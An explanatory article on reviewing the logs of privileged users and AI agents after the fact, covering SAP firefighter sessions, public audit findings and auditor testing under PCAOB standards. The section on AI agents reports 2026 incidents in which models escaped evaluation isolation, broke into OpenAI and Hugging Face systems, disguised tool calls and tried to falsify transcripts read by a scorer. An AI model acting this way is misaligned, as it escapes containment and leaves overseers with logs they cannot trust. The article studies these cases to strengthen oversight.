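# Reviewing the action logs of privileged users and AI agents after the fact

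## What a review of action logs has to establish

Most users of a company's computer system can use only a small part of it. For example, a purchasing clerk can enter an invoice but cannot pay it, and the colleague who releases the payment cannot change the supplier's details. A privileged user, or super-user, is a person or account whose rights override these limits. Privileged users are usually administrators, who can create accounts for others, turn security settings on and off, and change data that nobody else is allowed to change. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, can have equally broad rights.

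An organisation cannot rule out misuse of privileged access without giving up the work that depends on it. So it logs what privileged users and AI agents do, and has someone examine the logs after the actions have taken effect. This is called post-hoc review. In live monitoring, by contrast, a person or a program watches each action as it happens and may still be able to stop it.

### Why some accounts escape the normal limits

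Access limits can't fully constrain every user. Someone has to set permissions, and that person can also grant herself new ones, use them and then remove them. People who make repairs also need a way around the system's ordinary functions when those functions fail, such as when a faulty entry blocks the month's supplier payments at ten in the evening.

*Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) describes access control as the work of a guard, software that sits between a request and the resource it concerns. The guard checks who sent the request (authentication) and whether they may perform that operation on the resource (authorisation). It also records its decisions in an audit log, so that people can later work out what happened and why. The guard can stop an ordinary user, such as a clerk who tries to release a payment without permission, but it approves nearly everything a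 super-user requests. Those approvals establish only that the account was allowed to take the actions, so someone else has to judge later whether the person should have taken them.

Organisations can limit the misuse of privileged access before they have to review any logs. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the control catalogue of the US standards institute, includes controls that give users, and the processes that act for them, only the access their tasks require. Other controls restrict super-user accounts to specific staff or roles and divide duties so that one person cannot do serious harm without an accomplice. The staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. The catalogue also requires organisations to log every use of privileged functions, because these controls do not prevent all misuse. An authorised user may misuse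 a function deliberately or by mistake, or an outsider may have taken over the account, and all three can leave the same entry in the log.

A preventive control stops an error or misuse, while a detective control finds it after it has happened. Refusing the clerk's payment is preventive, and having a colleague read the administrator's log the next morning is detective. Lampson argues against relying more heavily on prevention because perfect defences are too expensive and keep people from doing too much of their work. He adds that people complain at once when they have too little access to do their jobs, but nobody complains about too much access until there is an audit or an obvious attack. If he is right, super-user rights will tend to be broader than necessary, and the later review has to deal with the excess.

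### Three questions and the records that answer them

Take an invented case. Late on a Thursday an administrator at a manufacturing company, Keller, logs in with a super-user account and changes a supplier's bank details. At six the next morning the automatic payment run sends 48,000 euros to the new account. At nine a reviewer sits down with these records:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action log | 23:41, account ADMIN_02, transaction "change supplier" |
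| Change log | 23:42, supplier 4471, field "bank account", old value ending 3310, new value ending 8027 |
| Session record | 23:30 to 00:15, account ADMIN_02 issued to Keller |
| Support ticket | 22:50, finance department: "Payment file rejected, please repair tonight" |

The reviewer has to establish what was changed, who acted, and whether the change was authorised.

To see what changed, she needs the change log, which records the old and new values of any data a user altered. The action log records only the commands or transactions that a user ran. An entry such as "Change supplier" doesn't show which details changed, and could mean just a new telephone number. She also needs the action log, though, because many actions alter no data. If Keller had exported the whole list of suppliers and their bank accounts, the change log would not show it.

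Attribution means establishing which person, account, agent or model performed an action, and on whose behalf. Both logs identify an account rather than a person, and several administrators may use ADMIN_02. The session record helps because it ties the account to Keller for 45 minutes (the next section describes the emergency access procedure that produces such records). But someone else could have had Keller's password, and the record does not show whether Keller acted on his own initiative or because the finance director had telephoned him.

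The logs contain nothing about authorisation. They show that a valid account ran a transaction it had access to, which would be true of either an honest repair or a theft. The reviewer needs to compare the entries with something outside the logs, in this case the ticket, in which the finance department asked Keller to repair a rejected payment file. It is unclear whether that request covered a new bank account number. The bank may have rejected the file because the old number was wrong, in which case changing it was the repair, or Keller may have used a real fault as cover. To find out, the reviewer will have to ask him for the document he worked from and then ring the supplier on a number she had before Thursday night.

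### What a later review can and cannot do

The reviewer reads the log three hours after the payment has gone out. She can restore the old account number from the change log, but whether the money returns depends on the banks and on whoever holds the other account. Lampson makes a related distinction when he lists recovery among the basic defensive strategies. Restoring data from backups helps a great deal when someone has altered or destroyed it, but it can't restore secrecy after someone has copied a customer list.

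Correction is still useful at nine o'clock, because without it next month's payment would go the same way. Lampson notes that an undetected attack is much more dangerous than a detected one, because the attacker can repeat it and the victims don't know they should act. Attribution also matters for the innocent, because every administrator who knows the ADMIN_02 password is a suspect until the reviewer has tied the session to Keller.

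Reviews also deter wrongdoing, at least in principle. In Lampson's account, a wrongdoer weighs the gain against the loss from punishment multiplied by the probability of being punished. Suppose Keller stands to gain 48,000 euros from fraud and would lose the equivalent of 480,000 through dismissal and prosecution. The fraud is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds one in ten. A log that nobody reads doesn't raise that chance, and Keller, who knows the office, probably knows whether anybody reads it.

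Lampson concludes from this that preventing attacks matters less than being able to notice them, repair the damage and punish the attackers, much as a town's safety depends more on its police than on its door locks. That seems right for a company that can absorb its losses and whose offenders are employees. He allows that avoiding mistakes matters more in national security, because the stakes are higher and no court can reach the attackers. How far his conclusion holds for a particular super-user therefore depends on how much that user could destroy before the review and on whether punishment can deter it.

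A company can also use the review to prevent similar incidents. The company in the example now knows that one account can redirect a supplier's payments without a second signature. It can add a preventive control to the detective one by holding payments to any newly changed bank account until another employee has confirmed the number. This may not solve the whole problem, though, because it closes only the route that somebody has already used.

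### AI agents as super-users

Suppose an AI agent makes the same change. The company has connected it to the supplier mailbox and the accounting system, with instructions to clear the inbox overnight. An email arrives with new bank details for supplier 4471, and the agent enters them through a tool call, a single action that an agent takes on an outside system, such as running a command or sending a request. The change log would contain the same old and new values as before. The action log would show the agent's service account instead of ADMIN_02.

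The reviewer would also have the transcript, which is the full record of one agent run: the instructions, the chain of thought, the tool calls and their outputs. The chain of thought is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers. The reviewer could find the email itself in the transcript, along with whatever the model wrote about it before changing the number.

Up to this point, the agent is like any other super-user. It works with valid credentials, and the guard lets it through. The older frameworks also cover it. Lampson counts programs among the parties that a guard must identify, and he lists good but gullible programs that take instructions from a bad source as a standard vulnerability. If the email came from a fraudster, that is a fair description of what happened with supplier 4471.

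Two cases from 2026 show what such a review involves after real damage. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in closed environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around their isolation and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July and identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, the second of which did most of it. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research examined the transcripts on site. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), puts the number of agents in the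 attack at roughly 700.

The other case consists of four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. After a search through 141,006 past runs, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added the fourth in September, bringing the total to four models and seven runs.

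The victims differed in how well they could answer the three questions. Hugging Face knew by 16 July, when it disclosed its break-in, that someone had been active on its servers, but OpenAI says it did not tell Hugging Face whose agents were probably responsible until four days later. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

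Agents differ from human super-users in several ways that make a review harder, and in one that should make it easier. The most obvious difference is speed. Keller changed one record in 45 minutes. Each of the seven Claude runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, by Anthropic's count, with no human turns, and in one of them the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. A reviewer who checks the log the next morning therefore has much more to correct after an agent's run than after a human's session.

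An operator can also run many copies of the same model at once. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board from which the attack on Hugging Face grew. Until shortly before then, many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared one credential, by design, for the server that supplied their software packages. An account name in that server's log could therefore refer to any of many runs. ADMIN_02 presents the same problem, but a company with five administrators can ask each of them where they were on Thursday night.

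An AI agent's chain of thought is weaker evidence of why it acted than it appears to be. It looks like a running commentary on the agent's reasons, which no administrator leaves, but models do not always put into words everything that bears on their actions. Anthropic conceded in September that its July report had relied too heavily on what Claude had written in making claims about what Claude believed. The rest of the transcript needs checking too, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

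Finally, an agent bears no personal liability. No employer can dismiss it and no court can fine it, so the punishment factor in Lampson's product is zero, and a higher chance of detection adds no deterrence. Any remaining deterrence has to act on the people and companies that build agents and grant them access rights. Agents may still behave differently when they expect someone to check, but not necessarily better. The agents in the Hugging Face case expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify the transcripts.

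## Reviewing emergency super-user sessions in financial systems

The session record that tied ADMIN_02 to Keller for 45 minutes comes from an emergency access procedure, under which nobody holds super-user rights permanently. People borrow a super-user ID for a particular job, state why they need it, work in a logged session and return the ID. A log reviewer then reads what they did and signs it off.

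SAP, whose accounting software is common in large organisations, sells a program for this called SAP Access Control. SAP calls the emergency access session a firefighter session, the borrowed account a firefighter ID and the log reviewer the controller.

### From the request to the session

SAP's training lesson *Preparing Emergency Access Management* gives two examples of when someone may need emergency access: an accountant urgently has to correct documents from an earlier period, or a technician has to repair an error that has stopped a business process. The lesson divides the work among three people: the user who needs the access, the owner of the super-user ID, who decides who may have it, and the log reviewer. Frank Rambo, a manager at SAP, advised in Mastering SAP that the owner and the reviewer should both come from the business department that the ID's rights affect most, because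 otherwise they won't know enough to judge the log.

According to SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC*, a user requesting super-user access must give a justifiable reason, and the owner approves the request for a limited time. Administrators can also assign a super-user ID directly, without approval. In both cases the user gets access to the ID, not permission for a particular piece of work. Rambo points out that users who have the ID can start sessions at any time and repeatedly. An owner's approval of access in January is therefore not evidence that anyone authorised a change in March.

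SAP's *Performing the Emergency Access Session* describes how a user checks out a super-user ID. He logs on to SAP Access Control with his own account, picks an ID and fills in a short form with a reason code, a description and the actions he plans to take. Reason codes are broad categories defined by an administrator, such as "System Maintenance" or "Quarter End Closing". SAP Access Control then opens a window in the accounting system, where the user works under the super-user ID, and emails the reviewer that a session has begun. If the user has to do something he had not planned, he can add it to the form with the "Additional Activity" button. Once he logs off, somebody else can use the ID.

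The accounting system logs the work under the super-user ID, so the reviewer needs the checkout record to find out who did it. Only one person can use the ID at a time, which makes the record reliable as long as nobody can skip the checkout by logging on with the ID directly. SAP's course lists an add-on that blocks direct logons as a prerequisite, but Rambo's instructions for version 10.0 describe it as optional. Without the add-on, the ID is effectively a shared account. SAP also offers a variant that temporarily gives users the extra rights on their own accounts, so that the logs show their own names.

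### What each log records

SAP Access Control uses the accounting system's logs of the work and doesn't create its own. A background job copies entries from these logs at intervals, and the program combines them into one report. SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session* lists five such logs, and SAP PRESS adds another, the table change log.

| Log | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
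| Transaction log | Which transactions (functions such as "change supplier") the user ran, and when | What the user did inside them |
| Change log | Changes to business records such as suppliers and invoices, field by field, with old and new values | Data for which SAP writes no change documents, and anything the user only read |
| Table change log | Rows that someone added, altered or deleted in database tables | Everything, until the company switches it on |
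| System log | "Debug and replace": the user pauses a running program and overwrites a value in it | The system log's other entries, which the report leaves out |
| Security audit log | Logons, starts of transactions and reports, changes to user accounts, file downloads | Events outside the filters that the company has set |
| Operating-system command log | Changes to the commands that SAP can pass to the server's operating system | Commands that someone runs on the server without going through SAP |

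The table change log matters because a super-user may be able to edit a database table directly. The ordinary "change supplier" function writes a change document with the old and new bank account, but a direct edit to the table usually doesn't. If the table change log is off, which SAP PRESS says is the default, the reviewer may see only that the user opened a table editor. A company can also have the log on without its reviewers knowing. Rambo wrote that the report in version 10.0 left out table changes, so anyone who wanted to see them had to look in the accounting system. SAP's course doesn't list table changes among the report's sources either.

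SAP's *Security Audit Log* explains that the system records only activities that match the filters, so it is worth checking the filters before concluding anything from a missing entry. The company can filter by user, event type and importance, and one importance setting is "only critical". The log can also record changes to its own configuration, which would show whether somebody narrowed the filters shortly before a session.

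None of these logs shows which records a user looked at. SAP PRESS warns that the result is "not something like a gapless monitoring solution". If a user reads through the supplier list and photographs the screen, the reviewer will see at most that the user opened the list. Web browser sessions are even harder to review. According to SAP's course, detailed logging is currently not available for them, so a company that allows them can't review that super-user work line by line.

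### One session, line by line

In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler's accounts payable department opens ticket 70614 at 15:40 on a Tuesday: "Supplier payment run locked by Pieper's session, Pieper has gone home. Invoices 8842 and 8849 from supplier 2087 still blocked although goods have arrived. Please release before 18:00."

Brandt, an administrator, checks out the super-user ID FF_FIN_01 at 16:58. He chooses the reason code "Payment run" and writes "Release run, ticket 70614". His planned actions are "payment run, locks, change invoice". The reviewer, Sommer, works in treasury. At eight the next morning she finds this log in her inbox:

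| Line | Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:58 | Security audit | Logon, FF_FIN_01 |
| 2 | 16:59 | Transaction | F110, payment run |
| 3 | 17:02 | Transaction | SM12, display and delete locks |
| 4 | 17:06 | Transaction | FB02, change accounting document |
| 5 | 17:07 | Change | Invoice 8842, payment block: old value "R", new value blank |
| 6 | 17:08 | Change | Invoice 8849, payment block: old value "R", new value blank |
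| 7 | 17:15 | Transaction | FK02, change supplier |
| 8 | 17:16 | Change | Supplier 3096, bank account: old value ending 6152, new value ending 0948 |
| 9 | 17:21 | Transaction | F110, payment run |
| 10 | 17:24 | Transaction | SM37, overview of background jobs |

Sommer reads the lines with the ticket beside her. Line 1 matches the checkout record. In line 2 Brandt opens the payment run, presumably to look at the problem. In line 3 he opens the screen for deleting locks, which fits because the ticket mentions a lock. The log doesn't show which lock he deleted, so he could have removed somebody else's as well. She notes this and moves on, since the worst likely result is that a colleague lost some unsaved work.

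In lines 4 to 6, Brandt opened the function for changing documents and removed the payment blocks from two invoices, whose numbers are both in the ticket. According to the ticket, the goods have also arrived. Someone who wanted to have a false invoice paid could have written the same thing, so Sommer looks up the warehouse's receipts for both deliveries and finds them. Lines 9 and 10 also fit, since Brandt started the run and then checked that the job had finished.

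That leaves lines 7 and 8. Supplier 3096 isn't in the ticket, and neither invoice comes from it. Brandt didn't list any supplier changes among his planned actions or add one under "Additional Activity". The change also took effect five minutes before the payment run started. Sommer opens the list of payments and finds 31,400 euros for supplier 3096, going to the account ending 0948. The bank will carry out the payments at ten.

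She first rings the bank and asks it to hold that one payment. She then uses the "Additional Information" option to send the review request back to Brandt for his comments. If she had started with Brandt, he might have taken until noon to answer even if he was honest, and he would have had a reason to delay if he wasn't.

Brandt replies within the hour. He writes that while he was in the system, a clerk named Ruiz phoned and asked him to enter a new account number for supplier 3096, because the supplier's email had said it was urgent. Ruiz confirms the call and forwards the email. Sommer calls the supplier on the number in its original contract, and the supplier says it has not changed banks.

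So the email was fraudulent, and Brandt appears to have been careless rather than dishonest. Two employees in accounts payable restore the old account number through the ordinary procedure. Sommer attaches the email and a note of her call to the supplier, and forwards the request to internal audit instead of closing it.

The company must decide what happens to Brandt. Alessandro, a contributor to SAP's user forum, lists the options after inappropriate use: withdraw the user's access to the ID, train him or impose sanctions, and in most cases correct what he did. The company also needs to fix FF_FIN_01, which could change suppliers' bank details although releasing a payment run does not require that. An ID limited to payment runs would have stopped Brandt at line 7. Rambo counts all-or-nothing rights like those of FF_FIN_01 among the weaknesses that audits typically find in emergency access.

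### What the signature means

Sommer had no button for rejecting the session. SAP's course gives the reviewer three choices: "Submit and Close", "Additional Information" and "Forward". SAP has a support note, *Reject button is not visible to Controller/Approver*, for customers who have looked for a Reject button.

SAP's experts also describe the signature differently. Rambo says the reviewer approves all the actions in the log, while Torregrosa (2019), in *SAP GRC Access Control 10.x/12.0*, says the reviewer only acknowledges having reviewed it. Under Torregrosa's definition, Sommer could truthfully have closed the request while the money was on its way to the fraudster. A company should decide which meaning applies, and ideally require a written note on every log line the ticket does not cover.

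A review may not produce a signature. SAP Access Control can deliver the log as a work item in the reviewer's inbox, send it by email, or leave the reviewer to look it up. Only the work item requires her to submit anything, and it records who signed and when, which auditors will want to see (the next section describes their tests). Before that option existed, companies devised their own ways to enforce the review. When jmsreyes (2009) asked on an SAP forum how others did it, one reply described a client that had every reviewer print the log, sign it and keep the paper for about a year.

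### Missing logs and the wrong reviewers

Sommer could find line 8 because the log arrived complete, which is not guaranteed. SAP's support note *EAM* (short for "emergency access management") covers sessions whose logs are empty or incomplete, or for which the reviewer never gets a request. According to the note, the cause is hard to find because most sessions are unaffected. SAP's *Firefighter Consolidated Log reports are empty for audit log, system logs* describes a report that is missing three of its logs, including the security audit log.

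Mismatched time settings are one known cause of missing log entries. itelligence's *The Importance of Firefighter Log Analysis for SAP GRC Firefighter Controller*, a consultancy's guide, tells customers to set SAP Access Control and the accounting system to the same time zone. Presumably the program looks for entries between logon and logoff, and finds none if the two systems' clocks are hours apart. A smaller difference could cut off the beginning or end of a session, which would be harder to notice.

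SAP's *How to retrieve missing logs* describes a program that fetches the logs for a chosen period and restarts their review. SAP PRESS's *10 Enhanced EAM Firefighter Features in SAP Access Control 12.0* describes a newer report that lets an administrator collect the logs again session by session. But somebody has to notice that a log is missing first, and a missing log looks much like a session in which the user did nothing. The simplest check is to compare the list of checkouts with the list of completed reviews. Someone who doesn't use super-user IDs should do this.

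SAP Access Control can also receive a log without sending it to anyone for review. SAP's *Firefighter logs are not processed when no controller is maintained* covers IDs to which the company has assigned no reviewer. When a reviewer has left, according to SAP, some customers download a summary of the open logs, get the new reviewer's approval by email and have an administrator close the logs. This clears the backlog, but administrators then close reviews of a kind of access they also use.

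The person who ran a session is the most obvious wrong choice to review it. SAP's course states that nobody can be both user and reviewer for the same ID. But itelligence lists two SAP support notes that customers have to apply to keep reviewers from approving their own sessions, so a company should test whether its system enforces the rule. The rule also doesn't stop two administrators from reviewing each other's sessions.

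SAP describes a software fault in which the system automatically closes or approves a request after the user answers the reviewer's question and returns it. Reviewers ask questions when they have doubts about a session, so these are the requests that most need a person to close them. If this had happened to Sommer, the request she was reviewing would have counted as reviewed as soon as Brandt sent his explanation, before she had phoned the supplier.

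### Vague reasons, late reviews and routine work

Sommer could match the lines because the ticket contained invoice numbers. If Brandt had entered "System Maintenance" and "urgent fix", every line in the log, including line 8, would have been consistent with his reason. Sometimes the reviewer has even less information. SAP's *GRC Firefighter log not showing the reason code details for reviewer* describes a log report that omits the description of the reason code. In version 12.0, a setting described by SAP PRESS partly remedies this by making users choose a ticket number from the company's ticket system at checkout. The reviewer can then compare the log with the ticket, provided that whoever wrote the ticket said what was wrong.

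The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026), which covers 27 of the largest federal bodies, offers some evidence on how these reviews work in practice. Of its 86 findings, 61 concerned IT controls, and 16 of those concerned the monitoring of access.

The Department of Social Services is one of the better cases. It uses SAP's firefighter accounts, and ANAO found that its reviewers had closed every session and kept the evidence. Some reviews had taken longer than the 14 days that the department's policy allows, and ANAO could not establish whether the delays were acceptable. It downgraded the finding from moderate to minor. That seems fair to the department, but 14 days is a long time for payments. Sommer had two hours, so a reviewer who read the same log on the thirteenth day would have met the policy but probably lost the money.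 Companies can set deadlines for these reviews in SAP Access Control, as SAPinsider's *Configure SLAs for Firefighter Audit Log Workflow Review* explains. The deadline for a session that touched bank details or payments should be measured in hours.

Reviews also run late because there are too many sessions. SAPinsider's *Putting Out Fires*, a consultancy's article, reports backlogs of unchecked logs that span weeks or even months, and says that at some companies up to 20 percent of the transactions in emergency sessions are not critical. These figures come from people who sell help with the problem, so they may not be typical. The explanation is still plausible. Security teams want everyday accounts to carry no risk, so they move any transaction that might be misused into an emergency role, and staff then need an emergency session for ordinary tasks. SAP PRESS advises against using emergency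 access to make up for poor planning or badly designed permissions. The Department of Social Services told its auditors that it was still defining how staff may use firefighter accounts when there is no emergency.

Even a punctual reviewer may not understand what she is reading. A finance manager can judge a new bank account number, but she won't know what "SM12" means unless somebody has explained it, and a debug-and-replace entry is even harder to understand. One SAP support note is titled *Firefighter Log Summary Report too much technical for FF Controllers*. Rambo's advice to choose reviewers from the business side makes this problem worse, although his reason is sound. An administrator could read the technical entries, but may not know which supplier changes are normal, and probably shares an office with the person under review. SAP allows several reviewers for one ID, so a company could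 have a finance manager and a technician from another team read the riskier sessions together.

### Super-users outside the procedure

All of this assumes that super-users go through the procedure. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs started using a new finance system, TechnologyOne, on 10 November 2025. ANAO found that the system had no controls for logging and monitoring privileged users, although the auditors had already raised the same weakness in other systems at the department.

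In two of those systems, the department could not show that it monitored privileged users. It said it relied on Services Australia, which runs its IT infrastructure. Services Australia told the auditors that it produced a report of adverse user activity and passed it on, but did no monitoring on the department's behalf. Apparently nobody was responsible for acting on the report. ANAO warns that such gaps could let privileged users make unauthorised changes unnoticed. It doesn't report that anyone did so at the department, but the department would have had trouble detecting such changes without monitoring.

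Houston had a smaller gap of the same kind. Houston Office of the City Controller's *HITS and ARA* (2026), an audit of the city's SAP payroll system, found that only automated processes could use most of the accounts with the highest-risk rights. But a person could have logged on to one built-in administrator account, DDIC. Someone using an account like this could bypass the whole chain of checkout, notice and sign-off. The city replied that it enables DDIC only for approved upgrades and maintenance, and disables it afterwards. The auditors rated the finding as a medium risk and recommended regular reviews of all such accounts.

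Auditors don't make all such findings public, so published reports don't reliably show how common these weaknesses are. For example, the San Diego Office of the City Auditor examined the city's privileged SAP accounts using system logs from May to December 2016. It disclosed that it had made three findings but kept their content confidential for security reasons.

### Ranking the lines by risk

Many companies prefer to have software sort the log before anyone reads it. *Explore.Firefighter*, a product page from the accounting firm PwC, says the firm's tool separates high-risk from low-risk activities so that reviewers can focus on the most critical ones. This is a vendor's claim, but the reasoning is sound. A reviewer with 400 lines to read will probably skim, and whether she notices a changed bank account on line 212 shouldn't depend on how tired she is. In Brandt's session, almost any set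 of rules would have put line 8 at the top.

The objection is that the rules only catch what their designers foresaw. Suppose Brandt had also unblocked a third invoice, 8857, from a company he secretly owned. The log would contain one more line of the same kind as lines 5 and 6, in a session whose purpose was to unblock invoices. A rule that scores types of action would give all three the same score. If that score was low, Sommer might never see the third line, whereas if she compared the log with the ticket, she would notice within a minute that 8857 isn't on it. The administrators may also know which actions score low, particularly if they maintain the rules themselves.

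The objection applies much more to hiding the low-risk lines than to sorting them. If the software moves line 8 to the top and leaves the other nine below it, Sommer can still read all ten. Software could also do some of the matching, for example by marking every invoice or supplier number in the log that does not appear in the ticket. That would have caught both the bank account and invoice 8857 without anyone having to predict either.

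Hiding the non-critical transactions would save little work, because even on the consultancy's figure it would shorten the logs by a fifth at most. Moving routine tasks back into everyday accounts, with a second person's approval for those that carry a risk, would help more. Emergency access sessions would then be rarer, and reviewers could read each one in full.

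## How auditors test whether the reviews work

The signature on a session log proves only that a reviewer clicked "Submit and Close". A reviewer who closes a 300-line log after four seconds leaves the same signature as one who checks every line against the ticket and phones the supplier. An auditor who wants to rely on the reviews therefore has to test them.

### Why auditors of accounts care about super-users

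Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep a listed company's accounts accurate. It requires management to take responsibility for these controls and to assess in each annual report how effective they were at the end of the year (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). The company's auditor must also report on the controls, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US.

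Super-users can get around the controls built into accounting software. For example, a program might block payment of an invoice until the warehouse has recorded the delivery. An auditor can test that program once and rely on the result in later years, provided that she verifies the program hasn't changed and keeps testing the general IT controls, which cover who can change programs, who has access to them and how the computers run. The review of super-user sessions is one of these controls. A super-user could switch the block off for ten minutes, pay a false invoice and switch it back on. If nobody really reads the session logs, the auditor has reason to doubt every automated control that a super-user could change.

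Companies currently need an auditor's opinion on their controls generally only if they have at least $75 million of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. In May 2026 the SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed to raise the threshold to $2 billion and to exempt companies for their first five years on the market. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would then be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a comment letter that Congress may not have given the SEC the authority to exempt so many. The law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules from the SEC's reform programme in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

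The 81% account for only about 6.5% of the market's publicly held shares by value, so most investors' money would stay in companies with an audited control system. But small companies, as the PCAOB points out, have fewer accounting staff to divide duties among. The companies that would lose the outside test are therefore probably those where a super-user is most likely to have a friend review his sessions.

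### Testing a year of reviews

Suppose the wholesaler where Sommer reviewed Brandt's session is listed in New York, and its auditor, Harms, has to test the reviews for 2026. Under AS 2201 he tests their design and operation. The design is adequate if a competent reviewer who follows the procedure could catch errors or fraud that would make the accounts materially wrong, which roughly means wrong by an amount that matters to investors. If the company has left the table change log switched off, for example, the design has a gap that no reviewer can make up for.

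To test how the reviews operate, Harms has to find out whether the reviewers follow the procedure and have the authority and competence to do it properly. The PCAOB ranks the methods by how much evidence they usually produce. Asking the reviewers produces the least and is never sufficient alone to show that a control works. Watching them is better, but *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, warns that people may behave differently under observation. Sommer, for example, would probably read more carefully with an auditor beside her. Inspecting documents, including the signed logs, is better still, and repeating the review is the strongest test.

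Harms first needs a full list of sessions, and SAP Access Control lists 212. AS 1105 requires him to test whether this list is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. He checks completeness against the accounting system's own security audit log, which records 214 logons with super-user IDs. Two of them have no checkout record, so nobody received the logs of those sessions for review. These two may matter more than the other 212, and a sample drawn from the list could not have included them. Harms also asks for a list of all other accounts with equally broad rights, since the first list covers only IDs that the company has registered in SAP Access Control. He checks accuracy by comparing the user names and times of several sessions with the underlying logs.

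The current wording of this rule is new. The older text, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, already required auditors to test company-produced information or the controls over it. Amendments adopted in 2024 added that those controls include general IT controls where they apply. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, as the PCAOB (2025) confirms, so for a company whose year starts in January, 2026 is the first year they cover. (AS 2201 also changes on 15 December 2026, but only in a planning paragraph and a new final one.)

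The amended rule leaves Harms with a circular problem, because the list of super-user sessions is only as reliable as the controls over super-users, the same controls he is testing. He therefore does better to check the list directly, as he did with the logons.

Next the auditor chooses which reviews to examine. AS 1105 allows him to test all of them, pick specific ones, draw a sample or combine these methods. A program can check all 212 reviews for simple faults, such as a user who signed off his own session. It can also calculate how quickly reviewers worked. Here it shows that a reviewer named Voss closed 31 sessions containing 2,900 log lines in eleven minutes on the afternoon of 14 October, a rate of more than four lines a second.

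Timestamps alone don't show whether a reviewer read a log, even when the calculation covers all 212 reviews. Voss may have read the logs earlier by email and only signed them that afternoon, so Harms has to look for notes or replies from the days before. A reviewer who leaves a log open for an hour, on the other hand, may have gone to lunch. The PCAOB says it designed the amendments to reduce the risk that auditors who use this kind of technology-assisted analysis will sign a report without enough evidence.

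Harms then picks all 17 sessions in which a super-user changed bank details or posted journal entries (entries made directly in the company's books). Because he chose these sessions for their risk, he can't project their results to the rest, so he adds a random sample of 25 from the other 195. A sample of that size can easily miss a single bad review, and a later section gives the odds.

### Repeating the reviewer's work

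For each chosen session, Harms takes the log from the accounting system rather than the copy in the reviewer's inbox. He compares it with the ticket before reading the reviewer's notes, so that the notes don't influence him. In Brandt's session he stops at the changed bank account, as Sommer did. The note of her call to the supplier is good evidence of a review, much better than a signature.

One of the sessions Voss reviewed looks worse. At 21:10 on 30 September an administrator posted three journal entries of 800,000 euros each, moving repair costs out of expenses and into the value of the company's machinery. This raised the quarter's profit before tax by 2.4 million euros. The stated reason was "Quarter End Closing", there was no ticket, and Voss left no note. He tells Harms that the session looked like ordinary closing work.

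He may be right, because some large repairs do count as investments. But he couldn't have known that from the log and didn't ask anyone, so the review failed even if the entries turn out to be correct.

Harms's own reading shows what an auditor would notice, which isn't quite what the reviewer would notice. He also has to judge whether Voss knows enough accounting to recognise such an entry, received a report that included the amounts, and could have challenged the administrator's boss. The company could test this more directly by having someone run a harmless session with a planted change and seeing whether the reviewer raises it.

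Even a well-written review note can be false. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that employees who collude may give the auditor false evidence that controls have been operating effectively. If Harms doubts Sommer's note, he can call the supplier himself. *AS 1105* generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

A pass from Harms would mean less than the company's managers might hope. His standards concern material errors in the accounts, and a theft of 31,400 euros from a large wholesaler is too small to be material. Under those standards, a review can also be timely even if it comes too late to stop a payment, as long as the annual accounts can still be corrected.

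### How auditors grade a failed control

The PCAOB distinguishes three grades of failure:

| Grade | Definition | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management, in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee as well, in writing |
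| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get past the company's controls | Management and the audit committee in writing, and investors through the auditor's report |

An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue an adverse opinion on the company's controls. The accounts may still be correct, and the auditor must disclose whether the weakness affected the opinion on them.

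The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. So Harms can't settle the grade by showing that the 2.4 million euros were booked correctly. He has to ask what else an administrator could have posted with the same ID and the same inattentive reviewer. If the ID can post any amount to any account, the possible misstatement is probably material. But an individual control can be effective without working perfectly, so one late signature among 42 reviews would not worry him much.

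Other controls can lower the grade. Suppose the finance director checks every manual journal entry above 500,000 euros each month and asks for the supporting documents. She would have seen all three entries, though her check is no protection if she ordered them herself. Harms can take the check into account if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement, but he has to make sure that it works and that super-users can't keep entries off her list.

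The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether deficiencies that affect the same account together amount to a material weakness. The two logons without checkout, the missing table change log and Voss's reviews might each be minor, but combined they mean that someone could enter the system unrecorded, edit a table unseen, and face no real review if they used the proper route.

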